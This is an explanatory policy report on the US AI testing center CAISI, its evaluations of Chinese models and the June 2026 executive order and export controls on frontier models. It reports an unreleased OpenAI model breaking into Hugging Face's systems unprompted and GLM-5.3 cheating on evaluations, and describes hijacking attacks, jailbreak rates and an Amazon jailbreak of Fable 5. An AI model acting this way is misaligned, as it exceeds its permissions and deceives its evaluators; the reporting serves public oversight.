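### Money and leadership

The center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its UK counterpart's budget, according to the AP report on ABC News. That implies a UK budget of roughly $80 million. Transformer's figures are broadly consistent. It put the center's 2026 funding at about $15 million because it counted half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It also reported that UK AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff.

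With $10 million, the center could employ 33 specialists for a year at $300,000 each, including overheads, but would have almost nothing left for computing. Transformer describes the staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. The head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work on language models at OpenAI. But the team is small and the companies set the release dates, so it has to choose between testing a new model thoroughly and having time to test the next one.

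The center also lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took over in April and was removed after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of the appointment, according to Goldman. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced Burns and resigned in July. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has been the center's acting director since then, and the center still had no permanent director in early November.

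### Reporting to the White House

In October 2026, The Information reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser. About six months earlier, according to Reuters' summary of the story, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the center's leaders closer to where the administration makes AI decisions.

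AP's account in November was less definite. Two former government officials said the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the center.

Critics see a loss of independence and fear that political staff could soften or withhold findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told AP that the hope is for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to shape policy in this area. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, had warned in May that evaluations could become "another political tool" for the administration.

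Others expect the center to gain influence and perhaps money, and recent events give this view some support. In June 2026 the center apparently tested an Anthropic model days before the government forced the company to take it offline, but its results seem to have had little effect on the decision, according to Transformer. Political officials and business leaders outside the center had more say. Staff who report to the White House might at least join the discussions next time.

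The center was never fully independent. It belongs to a department whose secretary the President can dismiss at any time, and Lutnick changed its name and tasks with a press statement. The move therefore makes existing political control more direct.

Both readings could be right, because the center's experts might gain more influence over decisions in private while the public learns less. The evidence so far is more worrying about publication, since Cairncross, who helped stop the reports in June, is one of the two officials the senior staff would report to. A critical report on a large American developer, published without a long delay, would be good evidence against the critics.

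### Questions from Congress

Members of both parties have asked about the center. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, sent the first letter on 26 June. Budd (2026) supported the administration's wish to secure critical systems but asked it to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that public findings help other researchers build better tests, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws.

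Three more letters followed in August:

- On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked which agencies and officials evaluate the risks of models and what CAISI's role is. The U.S. Senate (2026) letter also asked whether independent experts could take part in the government's benchmarking, and requested an unclassified answer within 30 days.
- On 5 August, Jim Banks, a Republican, sent the Treasury secretary questions about federal oversight of models that companies have not released, according to Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026).
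- On 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked Lutnick to justify the directors' departures, the removal of documents about the testing agreements and the block on model reports. Khanna (2026) also asked whether the center would keep testing Chinese models for propaganda and censorship.

Khanna's letter describes Fall's departure as a resignation, but it also cites public reporting that the White House had ousted him along with Burns. AP, too, calls his departure a resignation.

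The questions from Banks reveal a gap in testing before release. He wrote after OpenAI disclosed that one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being instructed to. According to the senators' letter, the incident happened during an internal evaluation. Several days passed before anyone identified the model as responsible. A government test shortly before launch would have come too late to prevent the break-in. CAISI would need access to models during development. Anthropic gave testers such access in 2025, but neither announcement of the agreements includes a general commitment to it.

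### OpenAI's proposal and the bills in Congress

OpenAI wants Congress to make the center permanent and give it more money. Its paper *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, proposes clear legal powers for the center, faster hiring and access to classified computers. The director would report to the Commerce secretary or another member of the Cabinet. Once the center had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to go through its tests before release.

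The center could recommend changes but could not block a release. Developers would have to publish the findings and explain how they responded. If the center missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would argue in Washington that week for more testing money and against government approval of new models.

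OpenAI has an interest in this design because a respected tester would examine its models without the power to block their release, and federal law would replace state laws on the same frontier risks. If Congress passed the testing requirement without the funding, the deadline could leave it with almost no effect. If three companies submitted models in the same month and the center could test only two in time, the third model could go on sale untested.

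The proposal would still require more than the current agreements do, because companies could no longer skip the test and the public would learn what the testers found. The duty to publish is probably the most useful part, because it would work even if the center had no power over releases. If a developer ignored a finding, customers, insurers and courts could draw their own conclusions.

Congress has so far considered smaller steps. A House committee took up the AI Security and Innovation Act in late June. According to Transformer, the bill would write the center's role into law, raise its authorized funding to $20 million and order a study of whether it should leave NIST. Another draft would authorize $100 million, but its sponsors had not introduced it by July. Establishing the center in law would make it harder to abolish or redirect, but Congress would still need to specify whether the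 center may publish what it finds about American models.

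## Public evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI needs a company's agreement to test an American model before release, but it can test many Chinese models without permission because they are open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. CAISI can download such a model and run it on servers it controls, as its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes.

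The leading American models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights and customers send requests to its service. CAISI can buy access like any customer, but the developer could then see the test questions, block requests or change the model partway through. CAISI also needs the developer's help to switch off the filters around a closed model.

Developers of open-weight models still control when testing can start, and once the weights are public, a bad result can only warn users. In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Kimi K3 before its developer, Moonshot AI, had published the weights. The way the model was hosted limited them to a selection of cybersecurity tests, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Z.ai, a Beijing company, said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while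 it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

The AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of China's most advanced models, and the first came out on 30 September 2025. CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other federal agencies.

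The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. CAISI repeated many of the scores in its December 2025 evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. The table shows some of them as percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
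| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

DeepSeek V3.1 was far behind in hacking, but it beat Opus 4 in mathematics. It also fixed more software bugs than gpt-oss, the only open-weight American model in the comparison.

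CAISI found that one American model did similar work for 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini. List prices alone are not enough to compare costs, because models use different amounts of text to reach an answer. A model priced at half as much per word costs 50% more to use if it writes three times as many words.

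The security tests produced the most worrying results. In simulated hijacking attacks, agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than those on leading American models to follow the attacker's instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. CAISI's announcement gives the ratio without the underlying rates, so it could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

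CAISI also used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics to test how often models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's positions, according to iHLS, a security news site. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Party narratives as the American models did.

In CAISI's December evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, the model's answers agreed with an average of about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when the questions were in Chinese, but only 7% in English and even less in Spanish and Arabic. A buyer who tested the model only in English would have missed most of the problem. These scores are not comparable with September's because CAISI had since enlarged the set of questions.

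### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month gap

In May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. It combined results from different benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing, with models treated as students and tasks as exam questions. The formula has the same form as the simple GLMM described earlier, with one number for each model's ability and one for each task's difficulty.

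CAISI estimated the model abilities and test difficulties that best fit the results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to five subjects: hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then put the abilities on a scale where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. These scores imply that Opus 4.6 would solve a task 76% of the time, and GPT-5.5 93% of the time, if DeepSeek's model solves it half the time.

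Finally, CAISI converted the difference in points into time. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also fitted a straight line to each country's record-setting models, and the American line was roughly eight months ahead.

A gap measured in months depends on the speed of progress as well as the difference in ability. If the American frontier rose by 50 points a month, a model 400 points below it would be eight months behind. If the frontier rose by 100 points a month, the same 400-point gap would equal four months.

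### GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

CAISI rated Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, as equivalent to the American models GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking. It did not give a gap in months, but the release dates imply gaps of about six months overall and four months in hacking.

GLM-5.2 was harder to hijack than earlier Chinese models. CAISI tried 31 public attacks and used the most effective one for each combination of target task and route, such as an email or a calendar entry. None succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system that kept generating new attacks. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American models.

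GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were less consistent. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI had it work as an agent on ten tasks that involved writing exploits (code that uses a software flaw). An attacker could therefore get help by leaving out the criminal purpose. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, although CAISI graded only whether the answers were compliant and detailed, not whether they were correct.

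Kimi K3, released a month later, was better at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and setting off an alarm had no consequences, so the result applies only to small, weakly defended systems. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run arbitrary code. The best American models achieved it on 20 flaws on average.

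NIST has also published an assessment of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August. Z.ai's description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all of its gains over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model. Z.ai reports that the model's scores on exploitation benchmarks more than doubled and that its hacking ability grew faster than the company had expected. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the model's ability to develop attack code had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). CAISI published its results for GLM-5.2 less than a month before GLM-5.3 came out, so they were soon a poor guide to what Z.ai's newest model could do.

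### Why other estimates of the gap differ

Other groups usually compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons are similar in practice because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its index of overall capability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also from Epoch, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in hacking. UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

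The shortest estimates use an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. *How far behind is open-source AI?* compares each new open-weight model with the first closed model to reach the same score on that index. By this measure, the gap peaked at nearly ten months around the release of DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and has since narrowed to about two to three and a half months.

| Source | Model | Subject | Gap in months |
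|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | 2.2 |
| CAISI, from release dates | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GLM-5.2 | Overall | 3.4 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | Overall | 4 on average |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

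Estimates of the gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro alone range from 2.2 to eight months, so differences in which models each group studied cannot fully explain the disagreement. The choice of benchmarks is a likely cause. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of roughly eight to ten months on private ones but four to six months on public ones.

CAISI's scores show a similar pattern. DeepSeek V4 Pro was seven points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and 34 points behind on PortBench, an unpublished test that involves rewriting programs in another language. Developers may have trained their models on public questions or tuned them to do well on familiar kinds of task. PortBench may also measure a skill that DeepSeek's model lacks. Whatever the reason, a buyer with unusual work should expect a gap closer to CAISI's estimate than to the 2.2 months based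 on the Artificial Analysis index.

The gap between open-weight and closed models also depends on when it is measured. If an open-weight model matches a closed one released four months earlier, and no better open-weight model appears for two months, the gap grows from four months to six. A yearly average will therefore differ from a measurement on the day of a release.

### Are the comparisons fair?

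In 2025, CAISI compared DeepSeek with the strongest American models on performance but with the small, cheap GPT-5 mini on cost. Each choice made DeepSeek look worse. According to iHLS, CAISI said it matched models for the cost comparison by performance, not size. This is reasonable, since a buyer wants the cheapest model that can do the job, but no single American model had both the top scores and the low price.

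In May 2026, CAISI published its rule for choosing an American model to compare with DeepSeek V4 Pro. It excluded models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, the unit of text that developers charge for. Only GPT-5.4 mini remained. CAISI then compared the cost of tasks that both models had solved. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. A method designed to favor American companies would probably not have produced that result.

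The safeguard tests have a more serious problem. In July 2026, CAISI tested the American models with the filters their developers provide to the public, but tested the Chinese models without any added filters. Z.ai's own service might have blocked more requests, and CAISI warns that tests of that service could give different results.

CAISI did this because people who run an open-weight model themselves get it without those filters. If the online retailer in the earlier example downloaded GLM-5.2 for its refund agent, it would have only the protections built into the model unless it added its own. A criminal would add none, and could also retrain the model to stop refusing. CAISI's setup is right for judging those risks, but it cannot show whether Z.ai trained its model less carefully than American developers did theirs. CAISI already had versions of the American models with the outer filters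 off for its capability tests. Running the safeguard tests on those versions as well would separate the effects of the model and the filters.

The language of the 2025 announcement also made CAISI look partisan. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". NIST's list of CAISI's tasks includes helping to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. A reader could reasonably wonder whether CAISI would publish a result that embarrassed an American company.

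The later reports use much plainer language and include results that favor Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek's lower costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. CAISI also says it committed to its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro before seeing the results. But the chart it placed beside DeepSeek's own results shows only benchmarks on which the model lagged. The full table on the same page shows DeepSeek narrowly ahead of Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, one in science and three in mathematics.

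Comparing CAISI's results with those of outside testers is a better check for bias than examining its choice of words. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was in a similar range to that of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, though GLM-5.2 was less reliable. UK AISI also found that it matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks. Both results are close to CAISI's.

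CAISI keeps PortBench, its hijacking test and its safeguard questions private, so outsiders cannot check them as they can the published tests. Secrecy keeps the questions out of training data, and publishing the biology questions could be dangerous. But DeepSeek's own tests put V4 Pro only about two months behind, and the company cannot examine the private questions that contributed to CAISI's longer estimate. CAISI plans to publish a detailed description of PortBench. It could also let another government's institute run the private tests and report whether it gets the same scores.

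### Safety findings and market research

The prices, download counts and mathematics scores can help a buyer or trade official, but they are weak evidence of whether a model is safe. Downloads matter for safety only because they indicate how many people a weakness could affect. By CAISI's count, downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. First-month downloads of Kimi K2 Thinking were a tenth of those of DeepSeek R1.

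The results on hijacking, jailbreaks and help with exploits are directly relevant to safety. A company can use them to decide whether to let a model read customers' email, or which filters to add first. Those decisions depend on how often attacks succeed, regardless of the developer's nationality.

Trade officials can use the gap in hacking ability to measure the American lead. Someone who defends a hospital's network can use it to estimate roughly how long it will be before a model without effective safeguards can carry out an attack that only closed models can carry out today. If UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months is right, that would leave little time to replace old software.

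The tests for political narratives are harder to classify. A model that gives a false account of history in Chinese is unreliable for anyone who asks in Chinese, and a foreign government could use it to influence people. Yet the Action Plan called both for these tests and for NIST to remove references to misinformation from the AI RMF. The administration could argue that repeating a foreign government's propaganda is a narrower and clearer problem than misinformation in general. The tests would be more convincing as a safety measure if CAISI also checked how often models repeat other governments' false claims, including those of the United States.

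CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 contains no test of alignment and no search for backdoors, although backdoors are in the center's mandate. Irregular's tests of GLM-5.3 came closer to testing alignment. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that they found the model violated instructions in some evaluations. With open weights, CAISI could go much further by studying a model's internal workings, retraining it to see which behaviors persist, and running the same scenario thousands of times without the developer knowing what CAISI was looking for.

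## The June 2026 executive order on testing frontier models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave federal agencies other than NIST the leading role in testing frontier models for one danger, skill at hacking. Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies, and it can impose duties on companies only where Congress has given the President the power to do so. Under this order, companies' cooperation is voluntary.

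### What the order provides for

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. They had the same deadline to design, with AI developers, a voluntary framework for giving the government access to models before release.

A "covered frontier model" is one whose hacking ability reaches a threshold set by the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency. The order contains no score, list of tasks or example. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that this leaves the term undefined. A developer cannot tell from the order whether its model qualifies and has to ask the government.

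Only hacking ability determines whether a model meets the definition. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that deceived the people overseeing it, would not qualify unless it was also good enough at hacking. The briefing describes this as part of a shift from AI safety, including alignment with human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

| Who | Role under Section 3 |
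|---|---|
| Treasury, NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Lead the work on the tests and the framework |
| Director of the NSA | Sets the threshold for a covered frontier model |
| National Cyber Director and the President's science adviser | Advise on the tests, the threshold and the framework |
| Commerce secretary, through the director of NIST | Advises on the tests and the framework |
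| CAISI | None specified |
| AI developers | Help to design the framework and choose whether to use it |

The NSA is a reasonable choice for judging attacks, because it has classified expertise in them. The other two lead agencies, CISA and the Treasury, are weaker choices. Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, and argues that the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead on AI risks. CAISI already had testing agreements with five developers, but the NSA director does not have to consult anyone from CAISI's department about the threshold.

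Under the order, developers would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days, after which they could share it with other "trusted partners". A developer that gave the government a model on 1 September could therefore give it to a bank or a power company on 1 October. The order sets no date for a public release, although news reports often describe it as giving the government 30 days with a model before the public gets it. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that the order neither defines "trusted partners" nor limits how long they can have a model to themselves.

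Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer five. The order has no rule for what happens if the testers need longer or disagree with the developer about a flaw. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but the President withdrew it hours before a planned signing in May, over concerns that it would slow American companies competing with China.

Three clauses determine the order's legal force. Section 3(c) states that nothing "in this section" authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Section 5(a) preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Section 5(c) prevents anyone from using the order to enforce a right against the government in court. Agencies therefore cannot use Section 3 to require a license, but Section 3(c) does not stop them from requiring one under another law, as the Commerce Department did ten days after the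 signing.

### The events of June to November

Most of the government's pressure on developers that summer came from outside the order.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Power behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs the order | Presidential authority over agencies |
| 12 June | Commerce bars foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a license | Export control law |
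| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to selected partners | A government request |
| By 27 June | Commerce lets a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 | Export control law |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls, and Anthropic begins restoring access on 1 July | Export control law |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has cleared a broad launch of GPT-5.6 | Not made public |
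| Early August | Agencies reportedly finish the voluntary framework but do not publish it | The June order |
| November | The Information reports that the administration is refusing to release information on the framework | None cited |

Anthropic had launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, with safeguards meant to prevent its use for hacking. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce that barred foreign nationals from both models, even inside the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

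The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had warned in the letter of criminal and civil penalties, as PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports.

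The trigger was a jailbreak by researchers at Amazon, who got past Fable 5's safeguards, used it to find software flaws and produced code showing how to exploit them. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It understood that the method was mainly to ask the model to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws. It said the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

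Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. The government published no technical findings to rebut them. The order's classified tests could not have produced any, because they were not due until 1 August.

Before the launch, Anthropic had also worked with the US government, UK AISI and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking help. Anthropic had warned at the launch that narrower jailbreaks would exist.

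Commerce relaxed the controls in two steps. In late June, Lutnick allowed listed organizations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls in a letter dated 30 June. Fable 5 returned gradually, and at first Anthropic could release Mythos 5 only to US organizations, as MLex (2026) reported the next day.

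According to Lutnick's letter, Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases. CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Spencer Fane. CAISI's judgment thus played a visible part in ending the controls, although its earlier testing seems to have had little influence on the decision to impose them.

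OpenAI's case involved no known legal order. The company showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6 and then, at the government's request, released the model first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because OpenAI had planned an open launch. At least 12 days passed between the limited release and the reported clearance for a broad one. OpenAI described the government's reviews as unsustainable, according to Axios.

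### Is using a model an export?

Export controls usually apply to goods, software and designs that leave the country. Commerce can also privately notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters concerned specific buyers, but the Anthropic letter was unprecedented because it applied to foreign nationals everywhere.

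The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives several reasons to doubt that the law allows this. Commerce cited a rule on military intelligence users in specific countries, including Russia and China, but it restricted people from every country and identified no military use.

The controls on foreigners inside the United States also depended on the idea of a "deemed export". If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California, the law can treat that as an export to the engineer's home country. This applies only if the company releases the technology itself. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question sees only the answer, not the model's weights or code. Commerce has treated cloud computing, which works in a similar way, as a service outside these rules. The rule applies more clearly to foreign Anthropic employees who handle the weights, since the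 weights and the network design together are the whole model.

Commerce's best reply is probably that access can transfer some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But the rules do not count sharing a program's compiled form as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

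The administration had weakened its own legal position in May 2025, when it dropped a Biden-era rule that would have put model weights on the list of controlled items. On 23 June 2026, the company Legion Legaltech sued over the Anthropic controls, but Commerce withdrew them a week later, which left the courts little time to decide whether they were legal.

### The argument that this is licensing in practice

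A licensing system requires companies to get permission before selling something and penalizes those that sell without it. Writing for the Center for American Progress, a liberal policy institute, Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now has one for frontier models. In his account, several steps together created the system. The government sets a secret standard, helps choose who gets early access and has shown that it can take a model off the market. Two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to a request that it could in theory have refused.

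Conner's main worry is that officials could abuse unpublished rules. They could approve one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other's, or delay one company's model while clearing a competitor's. Conner gives no evidence that either has happened, and accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Conner proposes a law that would let the government restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

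*The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes most regulation of this kind. Londoño compares the government's approach with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve new medicines before companies can sell them. The FDA can be slow and political, but it follows a known procedure, ties its decisions to specific risks and answers to Congress. Londoño considers the current arrangement worse in some respects than an "FDA for AI", because Anthropic had no published standard to meet and no formal way to appeal.

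In October, about two months after the framework's completion, Conner (2026) repeated the phrase "de facto" licensing in *The Many Open Questions*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare. The article adds no independent support because Conner had already made this argument. The agreement between Conner and Londoño is stronger evidence, because their institutes usually disagree about regulation.

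Anthropic had submitted its model to government testers, so Londoño goes too far in claiming that the Fable case shows companies will face retaliation if they do not submit to the tests. The case instead supports the complaint that a company can cooperate and still lose its product overnight on the basis of another company's report.

Companies may also join for reasons other than fear. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the largest developers could gain from an arrangement in which they and the White House choose who gets the best models first. They would have the government's authority behind them, and smaller competitors would struggle to get in. If that is right, a company's agreement to take part is poor evidence of coercion. But OpenAI's public complaints suggest that it would rather have launched at least GPT-5.6 on its own schedule.

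### The administration's position and the case for a mandatory test

The administration says companies remain free to release their models. In the order, the President refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and promises to work with industry. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order mainly as a way to strengthen the country's cyber defenses, and much of the text supports that description. Section 2 directs agencies to protect their own networks, help hospitals and local utilities get defensive tools, and set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials can coordinate the repair of software flaws.

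On this view, the export controls were a separate response to a specific security report. Lutnick justified relaxing them in late June by citing "diversion risks" (the risk that a product reaches people who should not have it) and the safeguards now in place. A defender of the administration could add that a power used against one company for 18 days is not a general licensing system, and that officials who hear of a jailbreak in a powerful hacking tool cannot wait months for a new regulation.

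The argument for acting quickly is reasonable, but it does not explain why the government gave so little technical evidence afterwards, or why it acted only against Anthropic if, as the company found, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same work. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Pentagon since February over limits on military use of its models. The administration's allies deny that the dispute played a part. Publishing the evidence would have been the easiest way to support that denial.

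Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat makes the opposite complaint in Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), arguing that the order should have made testing mandatory. A voluntary system reaches companies that already want to cooperate, but it can't compel a developer that is reckless, is controlled by a foreign adversary, or cooperates this year and changes its mind the next.

Rosenblat accepts that mandatory approval is hard to design for many AI risks, because experts disagree about how to measure them. Hacking ability is easier to measure, because a model either exploits a real software flaw or it doesn't. A regulator could base a legal threshold on hacking tests much more easily than on a judgment about whether a model encourages self-harm. The order already directs the NSA to develop the tests and set a threshold, so Rosenblat sees the remaining obstacle as political.

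Scoring a single exploit is fairly easy, but deciding what score should block a model's release is harder. Officials could reasonably disagree, for example, about whether Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts at a simulated network attack made it too dangerous to release. A mandatory rule would also have to account for models that cheat on tests or recognize that they are being tested. These problems do not rule out a legal threshold, but whoever set it would have to defend the number.

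Creating Rosenblat's system would also have required Congress to pass a law. The order cites no statute that would let agencies require approval of AI models, and *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* predicts that courts would have quickly blocked an attempt to require approval without one. Conner and Londoño also want Congress to act, and Anthropic stated on the day of the controls that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by statute. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much power the law should give the government, and few of these critics defend leaving the matter to private letters and requests.

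### What a developer could refuse

Whether the system amounts to licensing depends on what happens to a company that refuses. The answer differs for each of the government's actions.

| Government action | Could the company refuse? | Cost of refusing | Way to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a model under the June order | Yes | None in the order | None in the order |
| Asking OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | Apparently | None stated in public | No formal decision to challenge |
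| Export controls of 12 June | No | Criminal and civil penalties | A license application, private talks or a lawsuit |
| Accepting Anthropic's commitments on 30 June | Anthropic could break them | Commerce may bring back the controls | No promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal |

By this test, the June order is voluntary and the export controls were compulsory. The request to OpenAI is harder to classify, because the pressure to comply came from what the government might do next.

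A rough calculation shows how a small risk of a shutdown can make a company comply. Suppose a developer expects that refusing a request would avoid a 12-day delay like OpenAI's but might lead to an 18-day shutdown like Anthropic's. If a day of each cost the same, complying would make sense only if refusing raised the chance of a shutdown by more than 67 percentage points (12 ÷ 18). But a shutdown interrupts customers who already depend on the model. If each day of it cost five times as much as a day of delay, an increase of just over 13 points would be enough (12 ÷ 90). The government would not need to threaten anyone openly or carry out the threat often.

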